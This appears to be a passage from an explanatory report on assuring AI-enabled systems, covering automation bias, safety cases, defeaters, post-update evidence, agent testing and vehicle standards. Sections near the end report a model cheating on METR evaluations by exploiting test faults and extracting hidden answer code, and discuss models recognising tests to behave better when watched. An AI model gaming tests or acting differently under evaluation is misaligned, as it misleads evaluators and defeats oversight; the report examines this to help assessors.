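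The more useful figures for automation bias come from a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice. In those rounds, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following the advice and the public had an 18.2 per cent chance. Some participants had probably already given the wrong answer, so they had no answer to switch. Among those who had first answered correctly, the share who switched was therefore probably higher than these figures in both groups.

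The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets' military training may explain the difference, though the study can't show that. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description predicted accuracy, but the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions. If supervisors relax because they have heard that a system passed its tests, they are less likely to catch the errors those tests missed.

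### Measuring a supervisor

Before treating a supervisor as a safeguard, an assessor needs to know:

- the time to notice, from when a hazard becomes visible to when the supervisor recognises it
- the time to act, from recognition to a command that takes effect, including any delay on a radio link
- the share of hazardous errors that the supervisor overrides correctly and in time
- the share of sound actions that the supervisor overrides wrongly.

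A supervisor's average response time isn't enough evidence. A supervisor who usually responds in three seconds but takes six on one occasion in ten will miss a four-second deadline on those occasions, even though the average is within the deadline.

A human supervisor can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a planning aid makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. A supervisor corrects 16 of the 20 but also overrides 5 per cent of the 980 sound decisions, replacing 49 of them with wrong ones. The number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 53. To reduce it, this supervisor would have to override fewer than 16 of the sound decisions, or about 1.6 per cent.

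Kahn and colleagues cite the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser *Vincennes* as a fatal example of people rejecting a machine's output. They say the crew fired after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

A realistic test is hard to arrange because errors should be rare. If a component makes a hazardous error once in 10,000 hours, someone who supervises it for 1,800 hours a year will see one about every five and a half years. In the aircraft experiments, half of the advice was wrong and participants had to respond every time, whereas nothing needed the Tempe operator's attention for most of her drive. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

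More reliable automation can make people less vigilant. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A supervisor's record with an early, unreliable version may therefore overstate how well the same person would catch errors in a more reliable one.

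One solution is to hide a few staged errors in ordinary shifts. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. For the patrol boat, trainers could put a false contact on the display, or remove a real one while a second operator keeps watch. They would record whether the supervisor noticed, how long it took, and what the supervisor did on shifts with no staged error.

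The supervisor may also miss the same errors as the monitor. In the earlier example, the component and monitor together let through 1.09 hazardous errors in 100,000 hours. If a supervisor catches 80 per cent of those in all conditions, the rate falls to about 0.22. But if the supervisor relies on the same camera and radar and catches none of the errors in heavy rain, the rate falls only to 1.02. A sensor that works in heavy rain would then reduce the rate more than a more attentive supervisor would.

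## Assurance cases: joining evidence to a claim

For the patrol boat, the evidence might include staged encounters, simulation runs, detector scores and engine records. None of these alone shows that the boat is fit to patrol, so an assurance case has to join them in one argument.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose one top claim for every AI system in the US Department of Defense: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. This claim covers both performance and safety, though the example below covers only safety.

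### A safety case for the patrol boat

- Top claim: the boat is acceptably safe on patrol in the strait.
- Definitions: "acceptably safe" means that the boat comes within 150 metres of another vessel in no more than one encounter in 1,000. "On patrol" means with nobody aboard, in waves up to 1.5 metres and visibility of at least 500 metres.
- Missed vessel: the boat detects another vessel too late in no more than one encounter in 1,000. Evidence: the detector reported every vessel in time in 3,000 recorded approaches that its developers had never seen.
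- Wrong turn: the boat detects the vessel but steers badly in no more than one encounter in 1,000. Evidence: it stayed at least 200 metres away in 50 staged encounters and at least 190 metres away in 3,000 simulated ones, always with one other vessel. The pass mark in simulation is 40 metres higher to allow for the simulator's error.
- Breakdown: the boat loses power or steering in no more than one encounter in 1,000. Evidence: crewed boats with the same machinery have passed other vessels 3,000 times without a breakdown.
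- Assumptions: the boat on patrol runs the software that the team tested, and future traffic resembles the recorded traffic.
- Reasoning: a boat that detects every vessel in time, steers correctly and keeps its power will stay clear, so the top claim is true if all three hazards are this rare.

The reasoning is mistaken because the risks from the hazards add up. If each hazard causes one close approach in 1,000 encounters, together they can cause three, which makes the top claim false even though every sub-claim is true. The team can fix this by allowing each hazard a third of the total. Under the formula for failure-free testing, each hazard then needs 8,986 clean runs instead of 2,995.

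Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want the steps in a case to be mostly deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if its sub-claims are. They would allow weaker steps only when absolutely necessary. A reviewer applying that rule to the boat's case would have to check whether a claim of one in 1,000 can follow from three sub-claims of one in 1,000 each.

### Goal Structuring Notation

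Engineers often draw such a case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes as the most used graphical notation. Rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that divides a claim into sub-claims, and circles hold evidence. Solid-headed arrows lead from a claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows lead to definitions and assumptions. A small diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

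The boat's diagram would have the top claim in a rectangle, a parallelogram labelled "argue over each hazard", and a rectangle for each hazard with its evidence in circles below. This layout makes a claim without evidence easy to spot, but it wouldn't expose the mistake in the arithmetic, because every hazard has evidence below it. Real cases are also far larger. Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

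An assurance case can start from a pattern, a partly completed argument with blanks in curly brackets. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that patterns save effort and spread good practice, but that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

### AMLAS, for the learned detector

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building a learned component's safety case alongside the component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages.

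1. *Scoping.* Engineers decide what the detector must do for the boat to be safe, without mentioning any AI technique. For example, it must report a small craft 500 metres away in its correct position. If the boat also has a radar that finds small craft, they can demand less of the detector.
2. *Requirements.* The team turns this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. In the guidance's example, a car's detector must place a feature within five pixels of its true position, identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and do so whatever their pose.
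3. *Data.* The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. For the boat, the pictures should come from the height of its own mast.
4. *Learning.* Developers train the model and test it on the internal test set.
5. *Verification.* The team checks the model against each requirement, using data that played no part in training.
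6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model on the boat and test it there with the other components.

The team finishes each stage by filling in an argument pattern, and a bad result can send them back to an earlier stage. If the detector fails in glare, for instance, they may need a new robustness requirement and more pictures taken towards the sun.

The guidance gives two examples of how data can make a result unreliable. DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure learned from records that were 93.6 per cent male. In another project, a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. A reviewer who saw only the final accuracy would probably miss either problem.

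*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a public AMLAS safety case for a learned detector in a system that brakes for pedestrians. It counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the AMLAS process. AMLAS takes the whole system's safety requirements as given, so even a perfect case for the detector would not help if engineers had specified the wrong things for it to detect.

### SACE, for the whole boat

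York's other method, SACE, covers an autonomous system in its surroundings. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method's eight stages, which the table applies to the patrol boat.

| Stage | Work for the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the boat does by itself, in which conditions, and which encounters it may have |
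| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find the decisions that would be dangerous in particular encounters and conditions |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Set limits that keep those scenarios safe, such as a lower speed near anchored ships |
| 4. Safety requirements | Divide those limits into requirements for the sensors, software and engine |
| 5. Design | Show that the chosen design can meet the requirements |
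| 6. Hazardous failures | Find dangers that the design itself has introduced |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Show that the boat notices when it leaves its stated conditions and can then limit the risk |
| 8. Verification | Choose and justify the tests, run them, and link the results to the requirements |

The first stage depends on choosing the right level of detail. The guidance's example is an office robot whose designers list "walls" in its surroundings and forget that lidar can't detect some see-through ones. For the boat, listing only "vessels" might similarly miss the difference between a steel ship and a wooden one that barely shows on radar.

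Work on the sixth stage might also reveal a hazard that the patrol boat's case leaves out. In the June 2025 accident off California, one mistaken command released the safety lock on a US Navy drone boat under tow. If the patrol boat has a similar lock, its case needs to cover a fourth hazard, and each hazard's share of the total falls to a quarter.

SACE covers a single system before it enters service and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. The figure of one close approach in 1,000 encounters therefore needs justification from outside SACE. A boat with 50 encounters a day would reach 1,000 in 20 days, so the definition permits a close approach about every three weeks, which a harbour authority might well refuse to accept.

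Neither method suits a planning aid built on a large language model. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for traditional machine learning, and the other method is for autonomous systems, which a planning aid isn't. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what such models can do only after training, so they can't start from a full specification. A safety case is often built instead on the claim that the system is no worse than whatever people use now. But current practice may never have been formally approved. In DASH-3, judges accepted only 48 per cent of the human plans, so a tool could easily beat that figure and still produce many bad plans.

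### Attacking the case with defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim despite the evidence for it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false, such as a report that a sister boat passed 90 metres from a ferry. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because the distances came from the boat's own log. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the reasoning, as the sum of the three hazards did.

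Suppose the team has repaired the sum and a reviewer then raises three more doubts.

*Two or more ships may approach at once.* The existing evidence on steering all comes from encounters with one ship, so the team simulates 9,000 encounters with two or three. The boat stays at least 190 metres away every time. The 40-metre allowance for simulator error also came from single-ship encounters, so the team stages ten encounters with two ships at sea and finds that the allowance still holds. These results answer the defeater. If the boat had failed, the defeater would have been correct, and the engineers would have had to change the boat.

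*The boat may miss vessels at night.* The detector in the previous section missed 1 per cent of vessels by day and 10 per cent at night. The team can't improve the detector quickly, so it narrows the claim to daylight patrols. That answers the defeater only if the boat is back in port by sunset, so the case needs another sub-claim about what a delayed boat does after dark. Under the narrower claim, the navy also loses about half of its patrol hours.

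*Heavy rain may hide a small craft from both the camera and the radar.* The boat slows down when its radar picture becomes noisy, but the team doesn't know how often rain hides a kayak without making the picture noticeably worse. Finding out would take recordings from a whole rainy season, which nobody has made yet. The defeater stays open, so the authority must accept the risk, wait for the recordings or forbid patrols in rain.

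Some open doubts are small enough to set aside. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a case in which monitoring should detect every new kind of cyber attack within a day. The remaining doubt is assumed to be about how soon the monitoring detects an attack, not whether it does, so under Bloomfield and Rushby's method the assessor ignores it when weighing the evidence. The doubt about rain is more serious because it is about whether the boat detects the kayak at all.

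In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater, including who found it, where it applies, how the team responded and what risk remains. They complain that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". They also released a collection of cards from seven safety-critical systems.

One of the example cards concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio position reports to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumes that three sources are more reliable than one. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify the errors they share, and the drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing near the sun, may help with glare but can't help with radar clutter, which the card lists as another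 cause. The card rightly lists the defeater as open.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published the Nimrod Review in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

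BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The Review called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

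Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases more generally, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that authors should search for defeaters and write counter-cases, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes. This is a good answer if the search is honest. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors record doubts that are easy to answer and leave out the serious ones. They suggest outside assessment, but the Nimrod case had an independent adviser and still failed. Requiring the adviser to write the counter-case might help, because the adviser couldn't then simply approve someone else's document.

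The Review proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* says these should be succinct, home-grown and light on documents. That is hard to do while applying 16 criteria to every defeater. A team could keep full records only for the defeaters that might change the decision, such as the doubt about rain.

### Confidence scores

Some methods give each claim a probability of being true and combine these into a score for the top claim. If an assessor gives each of the boat's three sub-claims a 95 per cent probability and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. If they are not independent, the chance could be from 85 to 95 per cent, depending on how the doubts overlap. With 20 such sub-claims, the chance is about 36 per cent if they are independent, but could otherwise be from 0 to 95 per cent. The result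 depends heavily on an assumption about overlap that nobody has tested, and the 95 per cent figures may be guesses too. Gohar and colleagues, citing a 2017 study by Graydon and Holloway, add that authors can manipulate such scores to make a case look rigorous.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that they set no general threshold for accepting a case and leave practitioners to choose their own. Numbers are still useful where data support them. For example, 8,986 clean runs put a definite limit on one hazard if the formula's assumptions hold. For the rest of the case, a list of open defeaters is more useful to an authority than a score of 86 per cent.

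### Do assurance cases prevent accidents?

Industries have used assurance cases for over fifty years, according to Yu and colleagues, and standards such as UL 4600 call for them. Yet little research shows that they reduce accidents, and the effect would be hard to measure. If an industry averages two major accidents a decade and then adopts assurance cases that make no difference, it still has a 41 per cent chance of fewer than two in the next decade. Regulators may also change inspections and training at the same time.

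The best reply is that a written argument gives critics something specific to check. The Nimrod Review could say what the safety case had missed because the case was written down. But that helped only after the crash, and the people who were supposed to check the case earlier had not caught those omissions in the same document.

Researchers could test whether assurance cases help reviewers find flaws before an accident. They could give some reviewers the boat's assurance case and others the same evidence as ordinary test reports, then count how many in each group notice that the three hazards add up to more than the limit. This would measure how well reviewers find flaws, but not whether assurance cases reduce collisions.

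### Language models as authors and reviewers

Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models found some real problems but sometimes made things up or gave comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them.

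Newer models may do better. However, the study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, not for the share of a case's flaws that a model finds. A review could score well on all three and still miss the mistake in the boat's arithmetic.

*CoDefeater* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the defeater cards, used language models to suggest defeaters for two assurance cases. It presented this as a test of feasibility, not of the models' accuracy. Asking a model to suggest defeaters is probably safer than asking it to approve a case, because a false doubt takes up some of an engineer's time, while a false approval can leave a dangerous mistake in place. But checking 200 suggested defeaters at ten minutes each would take an engineer more than 33 hours, and the engineer may check the last less carefully than the first.

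## Systems that change after testing

The patrol boat's safety case assumes that the boat in service runs the tested software and that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic. Either assumption can become false after the navy approves the boat, because traffic changes and developers issue updates. Some systems also change during use by storing memories, connecting to new tools or continuing to learn.

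### Software updates

After an update, engineers use impact analysis to decide which earlier evidence still applies. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each claim in an assurance case to the models and results that support it. After a change, engineers could then sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and replace missing evidence according to its cost and its importance for safety.

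Suppose the patrol boat gets a retrained detector. The machinery is the same, so its record of encounters without a breakdown remains valid. The old detector's test results don't support any claim about the new one. The steering software hasn't changed, but it may respond differently if the new detector's reported positions fluctuate more, so the claim about steering is uncertain.

Regression tests repeat earlier tests on the new version to find anything that has got worse. An overall score can improve even when the new version fails on cases the old one handled. If the old detector finds 970 of 1,000 vessels and the new one finds 975, the new one may have found 25 that the old one missed and missed 20 that the old one found. Those 20 could all be of one type, such as kayaks, so testers need to compare results vessel by vessel. They also need fresh cases, since developers who see the same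 test set after every update may gradually tune the detector to it.

In a staged release, the navy installs the update on a few boats first and can restore the old version if something goes wrong. If each of two boats has 50 encounters a day, together they have 3,000 in 30 days. If none is a close approach, the formula for failure-free testing gives an upper limit of about one close approach in 1,000 encounters. But a fault that causes a collision once in 100,000 encounters would have a 3 per cent chance of appearing in that month.

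### Changes in the surroundings

A new ferry route can make the boat's evidence out of date even if the boat hasn't changed. The engine record probably remains valid, but the estimated rate of close approaches may not. Testers can recalculate that rate for the new mix of traffic, as with the detector's day and night results, but any new type of encounter needs new tests.

Changes in traffic are not announced the way software updates are, so someone has to look for them. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose run-time monitors that check the assumptions in the assurance case and reopen a claim when its assumption fails. For the boat, a monitor could compare the number, speed and spacing of nearby ships with the recorded traffic.

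A monitor can check only what its designers thought to measure, so it is useful to give evidence an expiry date as well, which forces a review even when no alarm has gone off. Suppose important changes in the strait's traffic happen at random, on average once every two years. The chance of at least one is about 22 per cent within six months and 63 per cent within two years. Evidence about traffic might therefore expire after six months, while evidence about the hull could last much longer.

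### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to AI-enabled medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the plan's three parts.

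- *Description of modifications.* The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test, with the performance it expects. It also states whether updates are manual or automatic, and whether all devices get the same one.
- *Modification protocol.* This covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It includes how to keep test data separate, what triggers an evaluation, the statistical methods and pass marks, and how to install updates, inform users and monitor devices.
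- *Impact assessment.* The manufacturer compares the device with each modification to the unmodified device. It discusses benefits and risks, including unintended bias, how the planned tests keep the device safe, how one modification affects another, and the combined effect of them all.

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of an imaging drug. The plan allows faster detection if accuracy doesn't fall below set levels. A retrained version that processes images 20 per cent faster, with equivalent accuracy, needs no new application, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug needs one because the plan doesn't include that change.

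Comparing each modification with the unmodified device prevents small losses from accumulating. Suppose a system detects 95 per cent of cancers, and a plan allows each update to detect up to one percentage point less than the previous version. After ten updates, the system could detect only 85 per cent, even though every update had passed.

These plans are optional, and the FDA describes their contents as recommendations. A manufacturer that wants to change an authorised plan generally needs a new submission. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes for devices.

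A navy could use a similar plan for the patrol boat. The plan might allow retraining with new pictures from the same camera, set the test method and pass mark beforehand, and require a new decision before night patrols. But it would work only for changes the developers can describe in advance.

### Systems that alter themselves

An AI agent built on a language model combines the model with tools, such as databases, software that runs the model repeatedly, and often a memory. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent which retains information can behave differently from one week to the next without any declared change to the system.

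Suppose a planning agent stores a report that a bridge is intact, then uses it in a summary and a supply plan. If an officer later corrects the report, the summary and the plan may still depend on the old version. Engineers need a record of where each item came from and what the agent derived from it, but few deployed systems seem to keep one.

Tests of the agent's plans apply most directly to the memory it had during testing. Freezing the memory would keep those tests relevant but remove a feature the operators want. Evidence about fixed parts is less affected by changes in memory. If a hand-written check blocks every strike order that lacks authorisation, and the agent can't alter or bypass it, tests of that check remain valid when the memory changes.

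A new tool gives the agent new information or new actions, so testers have to reopen the assurance case for the whole system, even if the tool works well alone. If the model itself continues to learn, its developers can handle the gradual changes as a series of ordinary updates by saving a version at intervals and regression-testing it before it goes into use.

### A review of 240 testing practices

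Richard and colleagues examined whether established test methods suit AI agents in command and control (the direction of military forces). They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified what the methods assume about a system. They also interviewed about a dozen people, chosen through personal contacts. They did not test any system, and classified programmes may have solved some of the problems with testing these agents.

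They found eight assumptions, which they put into four groups, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

Specifiability means that testers can set bounds in advance on a system's behaviour, its inputs and its connections to other systems. An agent that proposes unit movements might suggest moving a maintenance unit between two support areas or, an hour before the main attack, removing the unit that protects it. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" and samples only one could miss the dangerous proposal.

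Three more assumptions concern stability: repeated trials come from the same process, evidence stays current until someone declares a change, and the system's objective stays fixed. For example, an agent might maintain a naval group's picture of nearby ships. When the watch changes, the agent passes on its own inferences mixed with real observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. Those stored inferences also affect what the agent does next, but current practice doesn't require a retest because the software version is the same.

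Composability is the assumption that tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole. Three agents might plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for one operation. Each plan could be sound alone but use locations for friendly forces that conflict with those in the other plans. The fault would appear only when another agent combined the plans. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe output in 43 per cent of attempts by combining two models, but in less than 3 per cent when using either model alone.

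The remaining assumption, supervisability, is that a person has the understanding, time and authority to stop the system from doing harm. If an agent proposes 120 reallocations an hour, an officer has 30 seconds to review each one. Proposals may come fastest when the fighting is heaviest. A high approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that the officer has stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them.

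### Narrower claims that tests may support

Richard and colleagues think the public record doesn't support broad claims about how such agents behave as complete systems. They propose ten narrower claims instead and emphasise four of them in their summary.

- The agent is fit for a stated role in stated conditions, such as proposing supply routes but not selecting targets.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe series of steps even if the final answer looks acceptable. A second language model can help to review the steps, but its judgements need validation too. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.
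- A run-time monitor checks high-consequence actions against precise rules. It can check for an authorisation, but "follow the commander's intent" is too vague to program as a rule.
- Testers know how much the agent's behaviour normally varies between runs, so they can distinguish a real change from chance.

Detecting a drop in performance after a system changes can take many runs. Suppose an agent completes a task in 80 per cent of runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 70 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers need about 290 runs before the change and 290 after it.

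The other six claims concern finding the cause of a change, correcting false information wherever it has spread, and understanding how groups of agents interact. None of the ten covers supervisability, which Richard and colleagues leave for later research because it requires experiments with people and a measured baseline for the agent's behaviour. Many of the methods they suggest come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control.

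### One model with three scores

Test results for an agent can also depend heavily on how the testers score them. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published estimates of the "50 per cent time horizon" for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

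| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times. It succeeds honestly in six attempts, fails honestly in six and cheats in eight. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers discard those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success.

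METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. An authority that needs an agent to work by permitted methods should count cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model's capability, since the model might have solved some tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts instead left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The authority should decide how to score cheating before the test, and ask for the number of cheating attempts as well as the score.

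OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't alter its conclusions. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates from 11 to 78 per cent across models on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. One of the benchmark's creators says instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

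The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the AI systems. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

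METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. A good score on automatically marked coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does work that depends on judgement, such as military planning.

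### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR gives no figure for how much this changed the model's behaviour.

Even a partial ability to recognise tests could make results misleading. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one of every 50 real tasks, recognises 90 per cent of tests, and never breaks the rule in a test it recognises. It would then break the rule in one of every 500 test tasks, and would have about a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 of them without a violation. If it behaved in tests as it does in service, that chance would be 0.2 per cent. If it recognised every test, no amount of testing would reveal the problem.

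Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by using recorded real tasks and realistic delays, and by removing clues such as file names that contain "test". They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service, although serious violations may be too rare for a useful comparison.

A fall in detected misbehaviour could mean that a newer model behaves better or that it is better at avoiding detection. METR regards GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour as somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI detected and reported it. METR says that if a later model showed much less, testers couldn't determine why through a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

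### Continuous assurance

Continuous assurance means keeping the assurance case up to date while a system is in service. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework, monitors check assumptions and can track a confidence score for each claim. If the score drops below a set level, such as 0.95, the claim is reopened. The framework covers design, operation and later changes, but Abeywickrama and colleagues have demonstrated only the design stage, on an illustrative example of a robot that inspects nuclear stores.

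Monitoring of an agent should cover the tools it uses, the order of its actions and the contents of its memory, as well as its results. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it some of the same inputs as the system in service. If their responses differ by more than normal variation, someone has to find out whether the agent has learned something useful or gone wrong.

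The frozen copy also provides a fixed baseline. Suppose an agent's success rate falls by one percentage point a month. An alarm set to sound when the rate drops five points below the previous month's would never sound, even after a year, when the rate is 12 points lower. If the alarm compared each month's rate with the original rate instead, it would sound in the fifth month.

Richard and colleagues call the choice of thresholds for retesting, returning to an earlier version or withdrawing a system a primary unresolved issue. The choice is hard because a threshold that rarely withdraws an acceptable patrol boat can also be slow to catch a less safe one. At the permitted rate of one close approach in 1,000 encounters, a boat with 1,500 encounters a month averages 1.5 close approaches. If the navy withdraws the boat after five in a month, an acceptable boat would be withdrawn in about 2 per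 cent of months. But if the true rate triples, the boat still has a 53 per cent chance of staying below five in a given month. Counting close approaches is therefore a slow safeguard, and a single collision or an unauthorised action by an agent should be enough to suspend use.

Someone must also be responsible for acting on the alarm. Richard and colleagues want named owners for the remaining uncertainty and conditions under which evidence expires, and they treat fielding as a continuing decision. For the patrol boat, the supervisor on duty could stop a boat immediately, and the fleet's operator could suspend a software version on every boat. The authority that accepted the risk would decide when the boats return to service. That authority should have someone other than the developer check any fix, since Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company said it had fixed the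 fault.

The navy also has to decide whether approval continues until someone withdraws it or ends on the expiry date unless the authority renews it. Under the first rule, a missed review lets the boats keep sailing on the basis of old evidence, while under the second it keeps them in port.

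## Civil standards and certification

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system or organisation meets stated requirements. A navy can decide for itself whether the evidence for its patrol boat is good enough, but civil manufacturers and operators usually have to satisfy someone outside the company, though some only after an accident.

A process standard governs how a company works. It might require engineers to record the reason for every test. A product standard specifies what the finished product must do. Under the US standard for car brakes, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour must be able to stop within 70 metres, which anyone with a test track can check. Approval by a regulator is legal permission to sell or operate the product. Standards from private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law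 or contract requires them, so a company can hold a certificate for its engineering process without having approval for its car.

### Four standards for road vehicles

Suppose a driverless car fails to brake for someone pushing a bicycle at night. Four voluntary standards cover different reasons why that might happen.

ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a bug in the braking software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could keep control. The rating, from A to D, determines how strictly they must develop and check the parts involved. The standard assumes a human driver. A potentially fatal steering fault in everyday traffic rates only B if nearly every driver could correct it, but D if there is no driver.

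A car can also cause harm when nothing in it is broken. In its preliminary report on the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB said that the self-driving system was operating normally and had recorded no faults. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers list the situations that the sensors or software can't handle, reduce the risk from them, and search for others. They also have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, because the standard gives no figure. Neither standard deals with deliberate cyber attacks, which a separate standard covers.

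ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers how a team sets safety requirements for a learned component, collects and checks the data, tests the result and monitors it in use. A team following it should notice, for example, if the training set contains very few people with bicycles. It doesn't specify how many images are enough or what error rate is acceptable. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must later turn into a full standard or withdraw.

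UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. The company making the product must write a safety case that addresses the standard's long lists of topics, including maintenance, misuse and what happens after a crash. An independent assessor checks the case. The company must also choose measures that would show if one of its assumptions proved wrong once the product was in service. UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for driving or prescribe particular road tests, so two companies with very different crash rates could both conform to it.

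### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum put identical requirements into two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not require members to recognise each other's approvals.

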